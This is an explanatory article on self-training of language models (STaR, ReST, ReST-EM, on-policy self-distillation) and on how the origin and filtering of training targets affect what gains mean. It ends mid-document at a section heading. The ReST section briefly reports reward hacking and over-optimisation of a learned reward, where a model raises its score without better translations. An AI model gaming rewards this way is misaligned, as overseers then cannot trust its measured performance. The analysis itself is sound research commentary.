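# Self-training methods for language models (STaR, ReST, SPIN, Self-Instruct) and the origin of their training targets

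## Training a model on its own output: what a target is and where it can come from

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it wrote. Developers collect the model's answers to a set of prompts, keep the ones that pass some test, and train the model further on those. The best-known methods are STaR, ReST, SPIN and Self-Instruct. They appeal largely because good human-written solutions to hard problems take expert time and are therefore scarce. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) gives this scarcity as the reason for using model-written solutions. How a model can learn anything from text it could already write is less obvious. It depends a good deal on where the text came from, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

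### The loss, with and without a filter

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in view of everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text y gives p(y | x), the probability of the whole text after the prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning starts from a collection of prompts, each paired with a text that the model ought to produce, and adjusts the model's weights to lower this quantity:

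L = − average of log p(y | x)

The target is the text the model should learn to produce. The loss is high when the model gives the target a low probability, so lowering the loss makes the target more likely. The model in training is the student. The producer is the writer of the target and can be a person, a program, another model, or the student itself.

Self-training changes where y comes from and adds a filter. The producer writes one or more texts for every prompt, and the filter a(x, y) equals 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails. The loss becomes

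L = − average of a(x, y) · log p(y | x)

with the average running over everything the producer wrote. A rejected text contributes zero. Nothing pushes its probability down directly; it loses ground only because the accepted texts gain. Singh and colleagues write the same expression without the minus sign, as something to maximise, and put a non-negative reward in the place of a(x, y), which would also allow graded scores.

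Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the method most similar to filtered self-training, but it generally lowers the probability of failed answers as well as raising that of correct ones. It also keeps drawing new samples from the model as the model changes, whereas filtered self-training draws a whole batch from a frozen copy before training.

### One round on one question

Pencils come in boxes of twelve. Maya buys four boxes and gives away nine pencils. How many does she have left? The answer key gives 39. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model can write only four solutions to this problem.

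| Solution | Probability before | Ends in 39? | Probability after an ideal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| 12 × 4 = 46, 46 − 9 = 37 | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| 12 + 4 = 16, 16 − 9 = 7 | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| 12 × 4 = 47, 47 − 9 = 39 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |

In the generating step, the model writes a hundred solutions. The filter keeps those whose last number is 39, which leaves about forty: thirty sound ones and ten in which two slips cancel out. Training then lowers the loss on those forty, which is lowest when the student gives the sound solutions a total probability of 0.75 and the flawed ones 0.25, matching their shares of the accepted texts. More generally, the ideal student's distribution is the producer's distribution restricted to texts that pass. Singh and colleagues derive the same result.

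Accuracy on this question has risen from 40% to 100%, but sound reasoning has risen only from 30% to 75%. The solution with cancelling errors has become more common by the same factor as the sound one. It is a false positive, a text that passes the filter despite being wrong in a way the filter does not check. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a paper on collaborative self-play, calls this loop common practice in post-training. It guards against lucky guesses by first looking for sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward, then picking an example of such a sequence to train on.

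The last step is to repeat the process with the new student as producer. A second round on the pencil question would achieve nothing, because everything the student now writes passes. The filter also could not have added a fifth solution that the model had no chance of writing, because it can only choose among texts that exist. Repetition is worthwhile in practice because the model uses one set of weights for thousands of questions. Training on accepted solutions to some questions can raise the odds of solving others, including some for which no sample passed the first time. Easy questions supply more of the targets, since a question that the model gets right eight times out of eight supplies eight, and one that it gets right once supplies one.

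### Pseudo-labels and expert iteration

Training a model on its own output predates language models. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier trains on a few labelled examples, assigns labels to unlabelled ones, and retrains as if those labels were true. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used the most probable class as the label for each unlabelled image of a handwritten digit, and with only 600 true labels cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. Self-training usually keeps only the labels the classifier is confident about. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, explain that each round should cover only part of the data, because a classifier that labels everything at once and retrains on the result performs just like its predecessor. (Lee did label everything, but recomputed the labels at every weight update and phased them in slowly.) Confidence is still a weak filter, because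 a classifier can be confident and wrong. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that naive pseudo-labelling overfits to its own incorrect labels.

The other ancestor comes from board games, where the learner does get targets better than its own play. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, a neural network (the apprentice) proposes moves without looking ahead, while a tree search (the expert) uses those proposals to guide its simulation of thousands of continuations. The network trains to imitate the moves the search selects, and the better network then guides a stronger search. On a nine-by-nine board for the connection game Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the plain search, while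 doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of just 56%. The finished system won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with 10,000 search iterations each. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, as using the same kind of search to produce its training targets. Singh and colleagues treat expert iteration as a close relative of their own method, which uses random sampling instead of a tree search. The improvement in the targets must then come from the filter.

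### Validity and origin

A filter speaks to validity, meaning whether a target is correct by a stated standard. It gives no information about who wrote the target or with what help. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, a planning experiment that logs the source of every training example, treats target validity and target origin as two separate variables and lists six types of origin. Set against the questions one would want answered about any target, the six definitions look like this:

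| Origin type in Salas | Who wrote the target | What the writer had to go on | What admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural oracle | A generating program or an author | The valid solution itself | A verifier's check afterwards |
| Verifier-selected | Left open | No access to the solution | An independent verifier |
| Same-checkpoint self-distillation | The student's own checkpoint, running in another mode | Left open | Left open |
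| Stronger-teacher distillation | A separately trained teacher model | Left open | Left open |
| Diagnosis-steered | Left open | The verifier's reports on earlier failed attempts | Left open |
| Human-adjudicated | Left open (a person may have corrected it) | Left open | An authorised person, under a recorded policy |

The labels in the list leave out part of a target's origin. "Stronger-teacher" describes which model wrote the target and "verifier-selected" describes how it was selected, so one target can be both. The main targets in Salas's experiment came from the student's own slower "thinking" mode and also passed an external plan checker, so the paper uses compound labels such as "same-checkpoint verifier-selected self-distillation". "Human-adjudicated" could mean that a person rewrote the target or only approved it. These ambiguities don't affect the experiment itself, because its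 records store the model's identity, its mode, a fingerprint of the prompt and the verifier's verdict separately.

It seems cleaner to drop the types and ask three questions of every target:

- Who was the producer?
- What did the producer have in its prompt when it wrote the text, including any hint that developers later removed? (This is the generation context.)
- What filter admitted the text?

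Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, between the source of a model's experience and the signal that evaluates it. They also point out that the evaluating signal has its own origin. Answer keys provide human judgement one question at a time, while a reward model (a trained model that scores outputs) provides it in a reusable form. In the pencil problem, the model wrote every solution, but the reference answer, 39, came from somebody else.

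### One text, three origins

Suppose that the sound solution, "12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39", turns up in a training set.

The student may have written the target unaided. If so, it could already solve the problem some of the time, and a gain after training shows that it now does so more reliably. This is modest but real self-improvement, apart from any help the filter gave.

The student may also have written the target with "the answer is 39" in the prompt, a hint that developers deleted before training. Training on such targets may still produce a useful gain, but the gain is much weaker evidence of what the student could find alone, since working back from a known result is easier than reaching it, and some of the information came from the answer key. These targets also seem more likely to contain faulty reasoning. In preliminary experiments with this method, Singh and colleagues saw a substantial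 increase in solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning.

If a stronger model wrote the target, the student's gain from training on it shows that one model can teach another, but not whether the student can improve by itself.

The training prompt, the target, the loss −log p(y | x) and the resulting change to the student's weights are identical in all three cases. Nobody can tell afterwards from the text where the target came from, so someone must record its origin when it is written.

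### Pass@k: what was already within reach

Sampling many times gives an estimate of whether the student could have written a solution unaided. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the number c that pass the problem's unit tests, and computing

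pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct answer. With ten samples of which one is correct, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.41 for the same case, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. That difference is the raw material of self-training: correct answers that the model can produce but usually does not.

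Comparing pass@k before and after training therefore gives some evidence of what the training changed. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same, training has mostly moved probability among solutions the model could already produce; if problems that were out of reach become solvable within the same number of samples, training has moved the limit of what the model can solve.

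Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems with one sample each (k = 1), but the base models caught up and passed them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Because so many tries could produce correct answers by luck, the researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of 25 such questions that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, which suggests, though the sample is small, that the model was not just guessing.

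By contrast, training on a stronger teacher's answers in the same study extended the range of problems that the student could solve at all. Yue and colleagues credit new reasoning patterns from the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) disputes that explanation and concludes that the wider range comes from new knowledge. It bases this on a comparison that included a student trained only on teacher answers to questions that the base model could already get right. Both explanations attribute the wider range to something the student gained from the teacher.

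These results concern reinforcement learning. Filtered fine-tuning also depends on the model's own samples, but it may behave differently. The limit may not be permanent. The 2026 curriculum paper attributes it to problems on which no sample succeeds, which leave standard training with nothing to reinforce, and argues that a curriculum can get past it.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub. More than ten repositories there held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that supplied part of another benchmark.

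Memorised solutions ordinarily inflate test scores. In self-training, there is also a risk that a solution the student appears to have written unaided is a partly memorised copy of something a person published. The student is then the producer only in a formal sense. A correctness filter will not remove the copied solution, because it is correct, and a high pass@k does not rule out copying, since memorised answers raise it too. Changing the names in a problem does not make it new, so Salas compared fresh planning problems with 2,207 published ones in a form that ignores object names.

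## STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches a known answer

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop close to the one in the pencil example. The loop needs a large set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples, and the model writes the rest of the reasoning. STaR also has a second stage in which the prompt includes the correct answer, which makes it hard to tell from the training data where the targets came from.

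### One round

A round has four steps:

1. Developers put the worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, a rationale (the written reasoning) and an answer, and add a new question at the end. This is few-shot prompting. The model continues the pattern, so it writes a rationale and then an answer.
2. The filter compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the rationale if the two match.
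3. Developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the rationales that passed.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, they started with ten worked examples and 9,741 training questions.

In step 3, training restarts from the original weights every round to avoid overfitting. From the second round on, the producer is therefore a fine-tuned model, while the student starts as the original model and gets the results of earlier rounds only through the texts. Later work often skips the restart. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared the two options and found an average accuracy of 79.0% when training continued from the previous round's weights, against 73.6% with the restart.

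The filter also has a justification in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to raise J, the expected number of training questions that the model answers correctly:

J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ]

The model writes a rationale r̂ and then an answer ŷ, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 when that answer matches the key and 0 when it does not. The policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

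∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

The factor 1(ŷ = y) has the same effect as the filter a(x, y) in the loss. STaR only approximates this gradient. The model decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token, so each question yields one fixed rationale instead of a random sample. This reduces noise but may bias the search. Training also takes many steps on one batch, although the formula strictly holds only for text from the current model. Restarting from the original weights departs from the formula further.

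### Rationalization: writing the reasoning with the answer in view

The loop stalls once the model always gets the remaining questions wrong, because a failed question contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues address this with a step they call rationalization. For each failed question, they mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write a rationale in the usual style, so the model only has to explain why that answer is right. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct among five options.

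If the rationale ends in the marked answer, it passes the filter. Developers then delete the hint and add the rationale to the training set "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint", in the paper's words.

The training prompt for a hinted rationale contains only the question, although the model saw both the question and its answer when it generated the rationale. The published algorithm keeps hinted and unhinted rationales in separate sets until training, so labelling them would take almost no extra work.

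How much this matters depends on how the hint affects the rationales the model writes. In the pencil example, accepted solutions followed the producer's own distribution restricted to right answers. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as sampling from a similar distribution, p(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given both question and answer. If a hinted prompt produced exactly that distribution, the hint would only save time, because the model would have written the same rationales without it after enough attempts.

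A model given the correct answer as a hint, however, can write anything and then copy the answer. In an example from the STaR appendix, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key places him at a train station. The model writes that people wait for flights at an airport, then concludes, "Therefore, the answer is train station." Zelikman and colleagues call this hint short-cutting. They saw it in runs where they included some hinted prompts in training to keep the model from losing its ability to rationalize.

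A standard correction for training on samples from a different distribution weights each sample by the probability that the unhinted model would write it, divided by the probability that the hinted model would. STaR doesn't use these weights, so a rationale that the model would almost never have produced without the hint counts in full. This helps get hard questions into the training set.

### What STaR gained on GPT-J

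The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than the STaR model, fine-tuned on the answers alone, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, half a point more than STaR. That gap could easily be due to chance, because with 1,221 evaluation questions each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The STaR figures may be slightly too high, because they are the best development-set results from any round.

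The rise from 60.0% to 68.8% is the better evidence for self-training, because the model generated its rationales without hints and the accepted ones covered only 69.7% of the training questions. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because no baseline trains on unfiltered rationales. The STaR model also writes out its reasoning before answering, which the directly fine-tuned model does not do. Some of the gain may come from learning to write out reasoning, whether or not the rationales are filtered.

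Rationalization then adds 3.7 points. In the final training set, hinted rationales cover 8.5% of all CommonsenseQA training questions and unhinted ones 78.2%, so about a tenth of the questions used had a hint. The gain was larger when Zelikman and colleagues left the few-shot examples out of the training prompts, with accuracy rising from 60.9% to 69.9%. Rationalization did very little on GSM8K, where hints contributed only 0.5% of the training questions. The 0.6-point difference could easily be noise on 1,319 test questions, and the run with rationalization also had ten extra rounds.

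The hints mattered most for addition. The model added numbers of up to five digits in a scratchpad, with one line for each pair of digits and its carry. After 16 rounds, its accuracy reached 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. Few-shot accuracy on two-digit sums had been below 1%, and one round with hints (rationalization) raised it to 32%. Without hints, the model made little progress on sums of one length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

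### Does a right answer indicate sound reasoning?

Zelikman and colleagues state that the filter assumes rationales that end in the right answer are better than those that end in a wrong one. That is surely true on average, but how much better they are depends on how often bad reasoning ends in the right answer.

Suppose that a share s of the model's rationales is sound and always right, and that the rest are guesses that succeed with probability g. The unsound share of the accepted targets is then

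u = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

With s = 0.3 and 10,000 rationales, the filter has these results:

| Type of question | Chance that a guess succeeds | Accepted | Unsound among them | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 in 2 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 54% |
| Five options | 1 in 5 | 4,400 | 1,400 | 32% |
| Open numerical answer | 1 in 1,000 | 3,007 | 7 | 0.2% |

The filter is nearly useless in the first row but almost perfect in the last. CommonsenseQA has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, but Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics such as word similarity get about 30% right with no reasoning. At that rate, the unsound share would rise to 41%. They acknowledge the problem for yes-or-no questions and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning there.

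Difficulty has a large effect too. If only 5% of the rationales for a five-option question are sound, 79% of the accepted ones are unsound. And when the prompt contains the answer, g is close to 1, so the filter rejects almost nothing. Rationalization thus applies the weakest filtering to the questions that the model finds hardest. (The hint may also help the model to reason soundly, which would offset some of this.)

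The calculation treats unsound reasoning as a blind guess, and that is too kind to open-ended questions. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures, which makes less probable tokens more frequent, as an alternative way of getting more targets. The resulting models were consistently worse than those from the plain loop. In the addition task, the scratchpads drifted into meaninglessness, and Zelikman and colleagues blame right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Random guessing could hardly produce many correct five-digit sums. A more likely explanation is that the model could do some of the sums without using its scratchpad, as the baseline without working did 76.3% of the time. The relevant g is then the chance of a right answer that does not depend on the written reasoning, and it can be high even when the chance of a lucky guess is tiny. (ReST-EM, the method of Singh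 and colleagues, nevertheless depends on repeated sampling with a right-or-wrong reward.)

The appendix gives examples of rationales that pass the filter, all of which end in the correct answer. When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, the model writes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". Other rationales restate the question as the reason, or give the answer without any reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues give no counts, so these examples cannot confirm or refute the 32%.

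Twenty crowdworkers each ranked rationales for ten questions. Each question came with one rationale from the few-shot model, one from STaR and one written by a human. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one (p = 0.039) and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. The second figure mostly reflects the poor quality of the human rationales, some of which were gibberish or repeated the answer, and Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that it shows human-level reasoning. The ranking is mild evidence that filtered training improves the explanations, though it covered only questions that both versions of the model had answered correctly. It provides no evidence about rationales generated with the answer as a hint, because the STaR version had trained without rationalization.

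### AdaSTaR: changing which questions the model practises

Koh and colleagues measured how much easy questions dominate the training targets. On a science benchmark, ten rounds of training used the hardest questions once or twice and the easiest ones 10 to 13 times. AdaSTaR records the round in which the model last attempted each question and the share of attempts that were right. It evens out the training by prioritizing the questions attempted least recently and, among those, the ones with the lowest success rate.

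Favouring hard questions risks lowering s in the formula. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, check 100 accepted rationales per method on each of four datasets. They found that favouring hard questions raised false positives by 9% on average. It also reduced accuracy over six benchmarks, from 75.9% with ordinary sampling to 68.3%. To counter this, they use a curriculum. When the model's accuracy on the training questions is low, AdaSTaR updates the records of only a small part of the questions it has just sampled. The others, including easy ones, stay near the front of the queue and are soon sampled again.

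With the curriculum, average accuracy was 77.8%. AdaSTaR had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate competing method. These results come from a single random seed, so the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance, but the reduction in compute looks too large for that.

None of this fixes the false-positive problem, because the filter still checks only the answer. The curriculum only limits the further damage that the preference for hard questions would cause. Koh and colleagues also kept rationalization, with its hidden hint, for four of the six benchmarks. They turned it off for the two mathematical ones, where it clearly reduced performance.

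*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead concentrates on questions of middling difficulty. Of an average of eight samples per question, it uses three to identify those questions and the rest to generate more solutions to them. Across three models, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points over the best baseline. The method also scores the reasoning with a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge individual steps, and ranks correct solutions by their weakest step. This ranking can filter out false positives only when correct solutions outnumber incorrect ones, because the number kept equals the smaller of the two counts. When most attempts fail, every correct solution is kept whatever its score, and lucky answers are most common on those questions. The origin of the training targets is also mixed, because the starting model had already trained on solutions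 that GPT-4o had rewritten step by step.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A more direct repair is to filter solutions more strictly. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, keeps a solution only if it passes four checks: the final answer matches the key, a computer-algebra program confirms the arithmetic, a text search finds no quantity that changes value without explanation, and simple rules detect no impossible result, such as a negative number of people.

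The student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, it wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training question. In the first round, 78% of the solutions passed the answer check and 52% passed all four checks, so about a third of the solutions with correct answers failed because of their reasoning.

| Filter | GSM8K before training | After round 3 | After round 5 |
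|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Answer only | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Answer and steps | 80.5% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

On MATH-500, a harder set that the training had not touched, the step-checked model rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, while the answer-only model ended at 46.2%. (Majority vote in place of the answer key ended at 85.1% on GSM8K, close to the answer-only filter.)

This is the best evidence here that false positives do harm that a better filter can prevent, but the checks are loose. Only 80% of the calculations have to be right, so a solution with one error in five calculations passes. A solution also passes the arithmetic check if the program finds no calculations in it, and the check misses sums written in words. None of the checks test whether the model set up the right calculation.

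Zhang calls the rejected third "lucky guesses", which seems doubtful because a guess rarely gives the right answer to a word problem. Some of these solutions may contain errors that the model corrected a few lines later, or side calculations that the answer didn't depend on. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing bad reasoning, because no control run discarded the same number of correct solutions at random. The test also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, so part of the rise from 80.5% could come from learning to finish within the limit. That would affect the comparison with the untrained model more than the comparison between filters.

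Step checking addresses only the false positives that involve bad arithmetic. It would not help with the example of the dog and the squirrel. Zhang's loop has no hidden hint, because the model never sees the answer while writing. But the four checks could not detect such a hint, because a rationale that works backwards from the answer can have perfect arithmetic.

### Learning from a copy that sees the solution

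On-policy self-distillation makes the hint a permanent part of training. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, run one model in two roles. The student writes a solution ŷ from the question x alone. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, has the question and a reference solution y* in its prompt. It writes nothing. It reads the student's text and, at every position, gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

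L = average over positions n of D( p(· | x, y*, ŷ up to n) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ up to n) )

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The target is now a set of probabilities at each position instead of a text. Each token therefore gets its own feedback, whereas STaR applies the same feedback to every token in a rationale. Zhao and colleagues report matching a standard reinforcement-learning method while sampling at most 1,024 tokens per answer, compared with up to 16,000 for the standard method.

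This partly fixes the problem of the hidden hint. The student wrote the text from exactly the prompt it trains on, so the examples accurately reflect how the text was produced. The hint now affects the teacher's probabilities, which are an explicit part of the loss. The student still learns from information it did not have, so a gain is no better as evidence of what it could have found alone. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the teacher always gets the complete solution, a default that later methods adopted without justifying it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other versions that give the teacher demonstrations or feedback on the student's attempt instead.

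The false-positive problem remains in a different form. Training uses every solution the student writes, without filtering for correctness, and relies on the teacher to give useful guidance on each one. *B-OPSD* (2026), a variant whose teacher reads a brief the model itself wrote about the problem, acknowledges that this guidance "does not certify that a step or answer is correct".

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, tested the original kind of teacher on wrong solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Although the teacher had the correct solution in its prompt, it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping at the end of a wrong one. Where the writer had begun to reconsider, it assigned only 22.0% to the word that signalled this, such as "Wait".

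The gain may not come from the solution in the prompt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase et al., 2026) tested this by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint for the current one. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with a teacher that saw the matching solution, and 55.8% with a teacher that saw the unrelated one. The unrelated solution did better in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

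The teacher does need some context, though. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, a teacher with only the question reduced accuracy on the same benchmark from 23.2% to 1.2%, and one with only the final answer reduced it to 18.7%. Worked physics problems also did much worse than mathematical ones. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a worked solution not only tells the teacher the answer but also changes how it behaves in general, through the solution's style, structure and stopping point. Their result suggests that a gain after training with a hint may owe little to the hint's content. It does not show that the hint in STaR's rationalization was equally unnecessary, since there the model writes the whole target with the answer in view.

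Yin and colleagues deal differently with the teacher that accepts wrong endings. After every update, they replace it with the current student, again with the solution in its prompt. They also train on a second target that resembles STaR's. The model rewrites its own solution more briefly, and the rewrite enters training if it is shorter, well formed and correct. The reference is no longer in the context when the model writes, but correctness is still judged by the final answer alone, so a short rewrite with faulty reasoning can still pass. There is also a smaller version of the earlier mismatch between the generation and training prompts, because the training prompt omits the draft the model worked from.

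Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 19.5% to 66.0%, compared with 30.4% for the original method with its frozen teacher. These scores were measured with the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. With thinking switched on, the model already scored 62.1% before training, with outputs of similar length, so much of the gain may come from recovering an ability it already had. The 4-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, scoring 61.9% after training and 60.0% in thinking mode before training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 26.9% after training, below the 36.9% it scored in thinking mode before training.

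## ReST and ReST-EM: keeping the samples that score well

STaR needs an answer key, which translation lacks because a sentence can have many acceptable translations of differing quality. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) instead scores translations with a reward model trained on human judgements. Developers can then choose the minimum score for keeping a translation, and ReST raises that minimum as training goes on.

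### Grow and Improve

ReST starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human translations. It then alternates between two steps:

- **Grow.** The model writes many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them all. The human translations stay in the pool.
- **Improve.** Developers fine-tune the model on everything in the pool that scores above a threshold τ. They then raise τ and fine-tune again on the smaller set that remains, continuing from the weights they have just trained.

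The filter a(x, y) is 1 when the score R(x, y) exceeds τ. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, Gulcehre and colleagues took their thresholds from the series 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so the samples from one Grow step are reused in several Improve steps.

The targets come from an earlier version of the student and from people whose translations clear the threshold. The model generates its translations from the source sentence alone, without a hidden hint.

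Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on German to English, Chinese to English and English to Chinese. For German to English they drew 100 translations per sentence, 16 million in all, and compared the average reward (here out of 100) on sentences the model had not trained on:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filter | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
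| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO, a standard online reinforcement-learning method | 71.6 |

The second row is the control that the STaR experiments lacked. Training on unfiltered samples added one point, and filtering added nearly six more.

PPO also lost almost 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's score stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues take the drop as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without doing the task better.

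### When the score and the raters disagree

The reward model that filtered the samples also produced the rewards in the table, so they show that ReST raises the score it trains for. To find out whether the translations had improved, Gulcehre and colleagues had people rate them from 0 to 6, alongside translations from the model trained only on human translations.

Every version of ReST beat that baseline. But the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They scored one Grow step highest, although a second raised the reward further. This is over-optimisation of a learned reward, in which, past some point, raising the score no longer improves the quality it is meant to measure. In another test, the model wrote 200 translations per sentence and the reward model picked the best. After three Improve steps, the picked translations reached the highest possible reward, above the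 human reference translations. Given the raters' results, this is poor evidence that they were better than human translations.

Gulcehre and colleagues found two flaws in the reward model. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score, whatever its quality. The scores also varied far more for translations that people rated 3 or lower, probably because the reward model had learned mostly from good ones.

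The second flaw could interact badly with a rising threshold. Suppose that half the pool is good translations, with scores averaging 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other half is poor ones, averaging 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the filter does this:

| Threshold | Good translations accepted | Poor translations accepted | Poor share of the targets |
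|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97.7% | 25.2% | 21% |
| 0.80 | 50.0% | 9.1% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 88% |

A stricter filter helps at first, but it does harm once most of the scores above the threshold are errors. These numbers are invented, and the real pool can't have been this bad, since the raters still preferred ReST to the baseline. But a learned reward has to be accurate on the high-scoring outputs that the filter selects, and its errors are concentrated among them.

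An answer key or a set of unit tests fails differently from a reward model. Each solution either passes or fails, so there is no threshold to raise. Drawing a thousand solutions instead of ten does not change the expected share of unsound ones among those that pass. With a reward model, picking the top scorer out of a thousand favors samples that the model overrates much more strongly than picking it out of ten. A key or a set of tests does have to cover everything that matters, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

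### Deriving ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues adapted ReST to problems whose solutions can be checked as right or wrong. They excluded human-written solutions from the pool and started each round of training from the original pretrained model. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, an established method for fitting a model when some of its variables are unobserved. In ReST-EM, the unobserved variable is the solution that passes the check.

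Let r(x, y) be 1 if solution y to question x is correct and 0 if not. The model's probability of success on the question is

P(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y)

with the sum running over all possible texts. Maximising log P(x) directly is impractical, because there are far too many texts to add up. So take any distribution q over correct solutions, and multiply and divide by it:

log P(x) = log Σ q(y) · [ p(y | x) r(x, y) / q(y) ] ≥ Σ q(y) · log [ p(y | x) r(x, y) / q(y) ]

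The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The method raises the right-hand side, called the bound, in two steps.

**E-step.** Keep the model fixed and choose the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The answer is

q(y) = p(y | x) · r(x, y) / P(x)

which is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. With this q, the bound equals log P(x). In practice, developers sample from the model and discard what fails.

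The **M-step** keeps q fixed and changes the model. Only the term Σ q(y) log p(y | x) in the bound depends on the new weights, so raising the bound amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the accepted solutions.

The probability of success, P, therefore cannot fall from one round to the next. The new log P is at least the new bound, which is at least the old bound, which equalled the old log P. In the pencil problem, P starts at 0.40, so log P starts at −0.92, and a perfect round raises log P to 0.

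The guarantee covers only the training questions, and it assumes the exact q rather than a few dozen samples. It also requires the M-step to end with an objective value no lower than the previous model's, which is not automatic when training restarts from the pretrained weights. Success is defined as r = 1, so false positives count as successes.

### PaLM 2 on mathematics and code

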